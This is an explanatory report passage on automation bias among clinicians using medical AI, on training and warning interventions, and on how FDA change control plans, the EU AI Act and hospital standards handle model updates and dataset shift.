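The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes longer training in AI literacy, meaning the ability to use AI tools well, among proposed remedies. Chiang and Yin studied literacy lessons for the general public in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). The most direct evidence on doctors comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan.

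All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered suggestions. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

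The effect on the three altered cases was probably larger than the average over all six. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points over all six would mean a gap of about 23 points on the altered ones. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. Their scores fell by 14 points, but untrained physicians might have lost the same amount, or 30. Answering this would take a trial that randomised physicians to training or no training. It would also need to include correct advice, to test whether trained physicians reject more of that too.

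### Showing people where the model goes wrong

A general warning doesn't tell people which advice to doubt. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried to teach this with examples in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022). They assume a person facing a new case remembers similar past cases and relies on the model if it did better on those, and otherwise falls back on a prior habit. The teacher therefore tries to choose a few examples that cover as many future cases as possible.

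Their algorithm adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that would most reduce the person's expected errors. For a simplified version, they prove that the chosen set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best possible set of that size. The proof assumes that people generalise from examples as the theory describes, so the researchers also tested the method on real people.

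In the experiment, online workers answered questions about short passages with help from a simulated AI that was unreliable on some kinds of question. For each teaching example, the worker first answered alone and then saw both the correct answer and the AI's answer. The worker next saw a description of similar cases, with two contrasting examples that showed where the lesson stopped applying, and finally wrote a rule for when to rely on the AI.

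About half of the workers who received the training identified the kinds of question on which the AI failed, and their performance improved. They also learned where the AI was reliable, so they knew better when to trust it rather than just trusting it less. The other half did not learn the pattern, even though the researchers had built an AI with errors that were easy to describe. The researchers had first examined a real model, but it had only a few small regions of error, which made it less suitable for the test.

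In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried a more active exercise with 234 participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI classified each review and highlighted the ten words that most influenced its classification. During the exercise, participants corrected the highlights in eight reviews and judged whether the AI's classification was right, with immediate feedback. The researchers expected them to learn that both the advice and the explanations can be wrong, and to get better at telling when.

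After the exercise, participants relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. They underestimated how good it was and were no better at judging individual pieces of advice. He et al. suspect that participants saw the AI's weaknesses too early. The design may also have contributed, because the AI was wrong in four of the eight exercises and participants could reasonably have concluded that it was right only half the time.

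Teaching with examples of failure, such as the sepsis alert at Michigan, Mayo's stroke detector and the melanoma detector misled by ink, may leave clinicians with a low opinion of all models. To teach them how much to trust a model, teachers probably need to include successes in roughly their real proportion or say clearly that failures are over-represented.

### Practice with feedback

People can learn a good deal about a model by using it and finding out each time whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) recruited 200 people online and showed each 50 predictions from an AI, along with its stated confidence. The AI supposedly judged which colour had the most dots in a brief animation, but every colour had the same number, so participants could only go by the stated confidence. They guessed whether each prediction was right and immediately learned the answer.

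The researchers gave different groups different AIs. One was overconfident, one was underconfident, and one had its confidence reversed, so that it was more often right when it reported low confidence. A fourth was the standard for comparison. Each AI was right half of the time overall. The table gives the share of correct guesses:

| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
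| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants became better at judging when to trust the AI. With the overconfident AI, they believed 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. Over the same period, they came to accept 92% of its right answers.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a short formula. If c is the confidence that the AI reports and v is the person's own belief that it is right, then

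log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its reported confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A person with these values believes that an AI reporting 75% confidence has an 80% chance of being right. When the overconfident AI reported 75%, it was right only about half the time.

After each answer, the person compares the outcome g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the belief v. General trust, b, changes by a learning rate times (g − v), and w changes by a learning rate times (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)). If both rates are 0.18 and the AI is wrong, b falls to 0.46 and w to 0.53. The next time the AI reports 75% confidence, the person believes it has a 74% chance of being right. Many small corrections bring the belief close to the truth.

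In the last 20 trials, 44% of people with the reversed AI still got no more than 60% of their guesses right, compared with under 15% in the other groups. People can learn to discount a consistently overconfident model, but many can't learn that a model's signals have come to mean the opposite.

Label shift usually produces the easier problem. In the invented sepsis example, a nurse with enough feedback could learn to read the displayed risk of 47% as about 30%. But nurses get far less feedback than the participants, who received 50 answers within about nine minutes. A sepsis score also separates right from wrong alerts much less sharply than the AI's confidence did for the participants, where a perfect observer could have judged correctly 97% of the time whether the AI was right.

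### Warnings about single cases

Software can also warn people about a particular case instead of the whole model. In the second experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements*, warning participants when a case had values outside those in the training data brought their answers 35% closer to the best possible prediction. Marking ordinary cases as ordinary brought their answers 28% closer, and doing both brought them 49% closer.

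People who saw a mixture of cases had average errors 2.4 to 2.8 times as large as those of people who saw only one kind. A 49% improvement from both messages would still leave their errors about 1.2 to 1.4 times as large, assuming the second experiment started from the same level. In a third experiment, the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports a similar effect with a score based on how unusual the input was. Participants in an online study trusted predictions with a high score and were less willing to base a medical decision on those with a low score.

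A system can go further and withhold its low-confidence predictions, which is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found less harm from automation bias overall but more missed cases. One possible reason is that clinicians take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Messages about individual patients work well for covariate shift, because a computer can check whether a patient resembles the training data without knowing the outcome. They can mislead under concept shift, so they don't work there. For the COVID-19 model trained before mass vaccination, for example, a message marking a vaccinated patient as similar to the training data would encourage the doctor to trust an outdated estimate.

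### How the methods cope when a model changes

Each method depends on someone having certain knowledge, and a shift affects that knowledge differently:

| Method | What someone must know | After the model's performance changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General warning | That the model may be failing | The warning can stay the same, but people still can't tell which advice is wrong |
| Examples of errors | Where the model goes wrong | The lessons are out of date until someone finds the new errors |
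| Practice with feedback | The right answer, soon after each prediction | People can relearn, but only as fast as answers arrive |
| Warning about a single case | What the training data looked like | It works for unfamiliar patients and can mislead under concept shift |

Training with examples is the most vulnerable to change, because a rule such as "rely on it for questions about places" is useful only while it remains true. Mozannar and colleagues deliberately kept their AI fixed, but a hospital that trained staff on a model's known weaknesses would have to repeat the training after every update and every shift it discovered. Practice with feedback is the only method in the table that could let staff discover a new weakness themselves.

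### What the experiments can show about real drift

Many of the participants were students or paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of those nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on a task from their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Results from lay people may therefore exaggerate the problem in hospitals. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed many wrong suggestions even though they were experts doing a familiar task.

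In studies of simulated tools, researchers know which advice is wrong and can assign it at random, so they can attribute a fall in performance to the wrong advice. Records of a deployed system seldom allow this, because sicker patients may arrive and new staff may start in the same month that the model begins to fail.

Planted errors do not imitate drift well. The trial in Pakistan used wrong suggestions in half of the cases, and each was serious enough for an expert to recognise. When the kidney injury models in American veterans' hospitals drifted, they somewhat overestimated risk for most patients, and a doctor could not have identified any single estimate as wrong. Of the experiments on training, only the one by Li and Steyvers tests this kind of error, and its task did not involve patients.

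Experiments also differ from hospitals in when people see the model fail. Participants encounter the faulty model within minutes, and studies that Vicente and Matute cite found that people who see a model fail early tend to follow it less afterwards. Hospital staff may have used a model successfully for years before it drifts. Their trust would be harder to shift than a new user's, so the effects of warnings in experiments may well be larger than hospitals should expect.

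Experiments may also miss harm that builds up slowly. In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. A colonoscopy study reviewed by Sánchez found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after adoption, so other changes may explain the fall. If the effect is real, a warning to ignore the model will work less well the longer staff have depended on it.

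Better evidence could come from practice sessions in the workplace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its employees depend too much on an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends running simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and having clinicians assess the patient before they see the model's output. Neither presents a trial showing that these methods work. A hospital that logs its model's predictions could test staff on real errors by mixing past cases from before and after a known shift and asking which predictions they would follow. It could then count the good predictions they rejected as well as the bad ones they accepted.

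## How do regulators handle updates to a medical AI system?

Warnings and training for clinicians do not fix a failing model. Correcting drift usually requires recalibrating or retraining the model, which produces a version the regulator has not checked. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. It cleared most of them as moderate-risk devices after the manufacturer showed that each was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

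The tests behind such a clearance cover one version of the model. Retraining can change the output for any patient, including patients for whom the old version worked well. But if every retraining required a new submission, some manufacturers would delay retraining, and hospitals would keep using models that had drifted.

FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without asking FDA again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave FDA explicit authority for them. FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and replaced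 it in August 2025 with the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Plans are optional, but a manufacturer that has one must follow it exactly.

### What goes into a plan

The first of a plan's three parts is a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. These changes might improve accuracy, make the software compatible with more input devices, or improve performance for a defined group of patients (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the software, whether the software will change automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same new version.

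A local change gives one hospital, or even one patient, its own version of the device. This suits dataset shift well because patients differ between hospitals. But published tests of the device may no longer describe the version a particular hospital uses.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The manufacturer explains where it will get its data, and the test data must be independent of the training data and come from several sites. It states which parts of the model may change and what would trigger retraining. It sets the performance measures and pass marks in advance, and checks that the update hasn't made the device worse in other respects. Subasri and colleagues warn that an updated model can lose what it learned earlier, which is a good reason for that check.

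If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), an analysis of the December 2024 version, adds that the manufacturer may test again if it can resolve the failure or if the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting needs limits because a model that falls short of the standard can still pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

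The manufacturer describes how it will install the update, inform users and, if necessary, train them. It also describes how it will monitor the new version and which results would make it return to the previous one.

In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against particular groups. It compares the device with and without each change and describes the effect of all the changes together. The combined effect matters because small losses can add up. If an alert has a specificity of 92% and the plan allows each update to lower it by two points, the specificity could be 82% after five updates. Among 980 patients without the condition, false alerts would rise from 78 to 176, although every update had passed its own test.

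FDA takes a similar precaution when a company seeks clearance by comparing its device with an older one that has a plan for updates. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the company must use the older device as it stood before those updates. It can use an updated version only once FDA has cleared that version.

### Which changes need a new submission

A manufacturer can skip the new submission only if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer carries it out exactly as the plan describes. Otherwise FDA's ordinary rules on device changes apply, and in most cases the manufacturer will have to file. A planned change must also stay within the device's intended use, and generally within its indications, which are the conditions and patients for which FDA authorised it. The guidance includes worked scenarios, two of which Brown and Szewczyk summarise as follows:

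| Device | Change that a plan can cover | Change that needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Adding a new kind of prediction |
| Skin-lesion tool | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Adding heat imaging, or offering the tool to patients |

Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan without authorisation, FDA can treat the device as adulterated or misbranded, which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

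A manufacturer can list only the changes it foresees, which limits what a plan can do about drift. For example, a plan to retrain on recent patients could have reduced the overestimates of the pre-vaccination model that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients. Adding vaccination as an input would have been a better fix, but a manufacturer writing a plan early in the pandemic might well not have listed it, and adding it later would probably have required a new submission.

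A plan also applies only to software that FDA regulates as a device. US law excludes some software that supports a clinician's judgment from that category. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that one criterion for exclusion is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Hospitals may therefore receive risk model updates that no regulator has reviewed.

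### A chest X-ray model and a new scanner

Take an invented model that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so that radiologists read those images first. It finds 90% of collapsed lungs on the scanners for which the manufacturer developed it. Some hospitals then buy a new scanner that produces sharper images. The manufacturer has an authorised plan that covers new X-ray scanners within stated technical limits, and the update goes as follows:

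| Step | What the plan says | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Retrain if the model finds fewer than 85% of collapsed lungs on a new scanner | Radiologists' final reports show that it finds 78% |
| Data | Collect images from at least four hospitals and keep the test images separate | The test set has 400 images with a collapsed lung and 800 without |
| Retraining | Change only the last layers of the neural network | The manufacturer retrains those layers on images from old and new scanners |
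| Test on the new scanner | The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity must both stay above 85% | Sensitivity is 91% (88% to 94%) and specificity is 88% (86% to 90%) |
| Test on older scanners | Miss at most 8 more of 400 collapsed lungs than the old version did | It misses 4 more |
| Release | Notify users two weeks ahead and monitor results by scanner | The new version replaces the old one at every hospital |

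Whether an update passes depends on the size of the test set as well as the result. If the system detects 364 of 400 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 91%. The standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 400), or 1.4 percentage points, and the confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side. With the same sensitivity on only 50 collapsed lungs, the interval would start at about 83%, and the update would fail. A single hospital would seldom have 400 images of collapsed lungs from a scanner it had just bought.

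Suppose instead that the new version had missed 40 more collapsed lungs on the older scanners. The manufacturer couldn't release it to everyone, even though it was much better on the new scanner. The company might retrain it on more images from the older scanners and test it again. If the plan allowed local changes, the company could also release the new version only to hospitals that had replaced all their older scanners.

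Rolling back an update that was made because of shift restores the version that missed 22% of collapsed lungs on the new scanner. If the new version also did badly on that scanner, a hospital would do better to switch the model off for those images.

A notice based on FDA's recommendations might read:

> Version 3.2 replaces version 3.1 on 1 March. We retrained the model to read images from the new scanner. In tests on 1,200 images from that scanner, version 3.2 found 91% of collapsed lungs, compared with 78% for version 3.1, and wrongly flagged 12% of images without one, compared with 8%. On older scanners, it found 89% of collapsed lungs, compared with 90% for version 3.1. Flags will look the same on your screen. The FDA authorised this type of update in advance. The manual contains a history of all versions.

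### What a clinician learns from the notice

FDA addresses the guidance to industry and its own staff, so it reaches clinicians only through what manufacturers tell them. FDA may require manufacturers to tell users, in the labelling, that a device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, the labelling should summarise the change, the evidence for it, and the inputs and outputs it affects. A public summary of FDA's decision also outlines the plan, so a hospital committee can see which changes to expect.

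The invented notice meets these recommendations, but a radiologist could still misread what happens next. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients X-rayed on the new scanner have a collapsed lung:

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 16 | 18 |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 4 | 2 |
| False flags | 78 | 118 |
| All flags | 94 | 136 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 13% |

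The update halves the number of missed cases, but radiologists will mostly notice 42 more flags, nearly all of them false. A radiologist who has learned to watch for shift might reasonably report the increase as a new fault. Stating the expected number of flags in the notice would prevent this confusion, and a manufacturer that already has the test results could easily do so.

The notice also doesn't mention that the old version missed more than a fifth of collapsed lungs while it ran on the new scanner. A department that relied on the flags to decide which images to read first might want to know whether patients waited too long. FDA's labelling recommendations focus on the new version and its safe use, and a clinician who reads only that an update "improves performance" won't learn that the previous version had a problem.

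The notice also cannot show how the new version will perform on a hospital's own patients. FDA does ask manufacturers to describe any training that users will need, so a hospital that teaches staff with examples of a model's errors has a reason to ask for new examples.

Clinicians therefore learn little about dataset shift from the guidance, though it can give them useful facts about a particular update if the notice reaches them. A radiologist may never see a release note sent to the IT department.

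### Plans in other countries

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, and transparent, and it should consider the device's whole life. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), sets out the same five principles for medical software, whether or not it uses AI.

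The forum gives more specific advice on notices than the principles do. A minor change might need only a release note, while a major one that affects how a hospital works might need advance warning. Labelling should describe only the changes already in use, because describing planned ones could confuse users about which version they have. The FDA's approach is compatible with this, since the label can mention that a plan exists while the public summary describes the planned changes.

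National rules still differ. The forum warns that some jurisdictions may not accept plans, and some may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient. The same product could therefore be several versions newer in one country than in another. A doctor who reads a foreign study of it should check which version the researchers tested.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires a manufacturer to get approval from its notified body, an organisation that assesses devices before sale, for changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to the FDA's approach. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but if the system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to AI in medical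 devices, so there is no record of how well this works.

### The draft lifecycle guidance

A change control plan covers only what happens when a device changes, while FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on "lifecycle management" covers AI-enabled devices from design to use. Baumhardt argues that FDA should have issued the lifecycle guidance first. The guidance on change control plans contains detailed advice on collecting data and developing models, which she says manufacturers would expect to find in the lifecycle guidance.

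RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that two device industry associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked FDA to align the draft with its other guidance on AI. They also argued that FDA's existing software guidance is better suited to simpler models, such as linear regression and decision trees. Using the older guidance for simpler models would be a mistake when it comes to drift, because drift affected the simpler kidney injury models as well as the complex ones.

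The guidance was still a draft when FDA published its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 1 October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for that year include finishing the guidance and drafting advice on generative AI.

### Generative AI devices

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, complicates the idea of a planned change. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it, with 26 questions for the public. On its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA says that the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy, and that it doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

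Few generative AI devices, if any, have reached FDA. The Congressional Research Service finds no sign that FDA has authorised one. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, cites UpDoc, a product that FDA cleared in December 2025 and that includes a language model. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol operates underneath. Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device probably depends on how much of a device has to be generative.

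In the paper, the FDA sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device that tells someone to go to an emergency department acts more independently than one that gives them a risk score for heart disease, even if it adds "talk to your doctor." The FDA is considering whether to hold riskier devices to stricter requirements for testing, monitoring and control of changes.

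FDA says a manufacturer could monitor a device by rerunning the tests it passed before sale, having independent clinicians review a sample of its real outputs, or checking it for drift. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work.

Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can reveal changes in the device but not in the patient population, because the test cases stay the same. Reviewing real outputs can reveal both, but a small sample can easily miss a modest decline in performance, as with sepsis alerts.

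According to Arnold & Porter, FDA identifies three ways a generative device can change. The manufacturer can update or retrain it, the model can continue to evolve, or another company can update the underlying general-purpose model. Possible controls range from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorisation before the change, with options such as a change control plan in between. The manufacturer may not know about another company's update in advance, and so may be unable to plan for it. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates. It also proposes a voluntary file in which a model's developer could confidentially give FDA information, including commitments to announce updates.

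### Competing comments

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived, with widely differing advice. Much of the argument among specialists is about a proposal that FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues as the device and its patients change. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it sells engineering and regulatory services to such companies, but its point about one-off tests matches what Van Calster and colleagues wrote about external validation.

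Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one of every 2,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem about 61% of the time. Monitoring 20,000 real conversations would almost certainly uncover it if someone reviewed them all, but by then about ten patients would have received the advice. Relying on monitoring in place of some testing before release is therefore easier to defend where a wrong answer does little harm.

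Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will rely on evidence collected after a device is sold. FDA has said that such evidence could fill gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. She also suggests that FDA may need to amend its quality regulation. The regulation requires a manufacturer to verify a released device again when it changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any such change.

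The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, broadly supports the risk framework but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that different reviewers would classify the same device the same way. It opposes treating the framework as a new classification system. It prefers tests of specific tasks to FDA's idea of assessing a device's "competency" as if it were a trainee doctor. This preference makes sense for drift, because a manufacturer can repeat a task-specific test after each update and compare the results.

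Provider groups are more concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of the devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is convincing for a change in the model, which a doctor can't see, but less so for a change in the hospital, such as Clalit's new enzyme test, which the laboratory staff knew about first.

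The sides split in a similar way when FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in general. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies opposed new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the companies' argument that the quality regulation is already enough. For generative devices, Lenz's objection applies to that argument, because the regulation ties retesting to changes the manufacturer makes.

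## Who must watch the system after it is in use?

Manufacturers and hospitals have legal duties to watch AI systems in use, but many of these duties begin only after a patient is seriously harmed. Routine monitoring, which could detect shift earlier, is often voluntary.

| Who | Main duty | Legal force | Training it presumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers | Collect safety information after sale and report serious incidents | Binding, with different rules in the US, EU, Britain and Canada | Knowledge of the reporting rules |
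| Hospitals in the EU | Appoint overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes a risk | Binding for AI in medical devices from August 2028 | Overseers need "competence, training and authority", which the law does not define |
| Hospitals in the US | Report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | Binding | Knowledge of the reporting rules |
| Hospitals in the US | Monitor AI systems and train staff to use them | Voluntary guidance | Training that fits each person's role |
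| Radiology departments in the US | Test AI systems locally and share results with a registry | Voluntary | A governance group that can interpret the results |
| Individual clinicians | Notice problems, override the system and report | Depends mostly on the employer and on professional rules | Awareness of the system's limits and of automation bias |

### What manufacturers must do

American manufacturers must report to FDA, usually within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it recurred. FDA does not generally require them to keep measuring a model's accuracy at each hospital, though a manufacturer with a change control plan must do the monitoring set out in that plan.

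Sandalow, Adams and Loud explain in *FDA Oversight* (2025) that the FDA developed its approach for devices that stay the same after sale. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that testing before sale is still necessary but not enough, because some faults appear only after the data have gradually changed. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment. Crowell & Moring (2025), a law firm, notes that the request set no new expectations for manufacturers.

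European device law already requires manufacturers to gather data after sale. The AI Act adds a duty to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, with a template. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to plan their surveillance and to report serious incidents within 15 days at most.

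To recognise a decline, a manufacturer needs an earlier measurement to compare against. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. Many manufacturers have accuracy figures from before sale, so they could still detect a fall in accuracy. But for nearly all these devices, nobody has measured the benefit to patients, which a fall in accuracy might reduce.

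### What the EU asks of hospitals

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official online text of deployers' duties, contains several that bear on shift:

| Duty of the hospital | What it means for dataset shift |
| --- | --- |
| Make sure the input data are relevant and representative, as far as the hospital controls them | It could cover a change such as Mayo's lower radiation dose for CT scans |
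| Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use | The monitoring can be only as good as the manufacturer's instructions |
| Suspend the system, and tell the manufacturer and the authorities, if there is reason to think it may present a risk | The hospital must decide how large a decline counts as a risk |
| Report serious incidents immediately | It catches harm that someone has already linked to the system |
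| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Some outcomes take longer than that to arrive |

The duty on input data comes closest to a rule against covariate shift, and a hospital can act on it without waiting for outcomes. It doesn't cover concept shift, which can happen even when the inputs stay the same.

The rule on suspension is harder to apply because Article 26 gives no figure for deciding when to suspend a system. If the share of correct sepsis alerts fell from 47% to 30%, a hospital could argue that the alert was still better than none. A hospital could avoid arguing about the limit later by agreeing one with the manufacturer before the system goes live.

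Keeping logs for six months would not be enough for a model like Clalit's, which predicts hospital care over the following year, because the hospital would delete each prediction before it could compare it with the full year's outcome. Article 26 says that the period must suit the system's purpose, so a hospital with such a model should keep its logs for well over a year.

Under a separate provision, Article 14, manufacturers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand the system's limits, detect unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

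Overseers need a lot of awareness to meet these provisions. Wrong suggestions misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of AI training, and a single overseer sees too few alerts to notice a modest decline in performance. Hospitals therefore need to give overseers pooled results as well as training if they want them to detect unexpected performance. The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires can reasonably be read to include these results, though the text doesn't mention statistics.

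The July 2026 amendment weakened the Act's general training duty. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI had enough AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Union explains in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The requirement to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training remains, but it hasn't taken effect yet.

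### When the EU duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendment postponed this date from August 2027. For AI systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as triaging emergency patients, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A model can drift without any change in its design, so a hospital could keep using a sepsis model from 2027 as it became less accurate, without having to meet the duties in Article 26. The exemption may also discourage manufacturers from redesigning old models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may bring in many public hospitals.

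The rules could also change before they start. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that in December 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements. Under the proposal, the Commission could have restored requirements through later legislation. Parliament and the member states declined to include the exemption in the July amendment, and *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, an update from the law firm Gleiss Lutz, treats the matter as closed. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, regrets that devices did not get the same relief as machinery. But Taylor Wessing (2026), a third, expects the overlap between the two sets of rules to be settled mainly in the forthcoming revision of the device regulations. A hospital planning for 2028 can rely on the text in force, though some details may change.

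Some patients use AI devices with no hospital involved, such as the wearable heart monitors and diabetes apps that Sandalow and colleagues mention. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, the Act places no deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. That is sensible, since a patient can't be expected to monitor a model, but it leaves only the manufacturer to watch for shift at home.

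### Rules and voluntary standards for American hospitals

American hospitals must report to the manufacturer when a device may have contributed to a serious injury, and also to FDA when it may have contributed to a death. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Since December 2019, Canadian hospitals have had to report serious device incidents to Health Canada within 30 days.

The broader standard for AI in American hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, published guidance on responsible use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Its seven elements include a governance structure, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, checks for bias, and education and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should monitor riskier systems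 more closely, so a system that influences treatment gets more attention than one that schedules appointments.

The Joint Commission published the guidance without making it a condition of accreditation. Hospitals lose little by ignoring it, but it gives a committee a respected document to show a reluctant finance director. The guidance also does not settle the hard statistical choices, such as how many cases to check and how large a decline matters.

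In 2024 the American College of Radiology began to recognise departments that keep an inventory of their AI systems, run a governance group, test each system locally before use and monitor it afterwards. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which checks a system's findings against the radiologist's final report and shows each department how its results compare with those elsewhere. The registry also collects details such as the make of scanner, which can help a department find out whether a decline in performance began with new equipment.

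Radiology suits this method because the comparison can be made within hours or days. But the radiologist has usually seen the AI's suggestion before writing the report. If wrong suggestions sway radiologists in practice as they did in Dratsch's mammography experiment, some of the AI's errors will end up in the reports and count as agreement. A registry will then tend to underestimate any decline in the AI's performance.

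Hospitals also depend on what their suppliers tell them. The US government certifies electronic record software, and a proposed rule called HTI-5 would have removed more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support. ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, commented in February 2026 on the proposal's implications for patients. If suppliers disclose less about how they built a model, a committee will find it harder to recognise patients unlike those in the development data.

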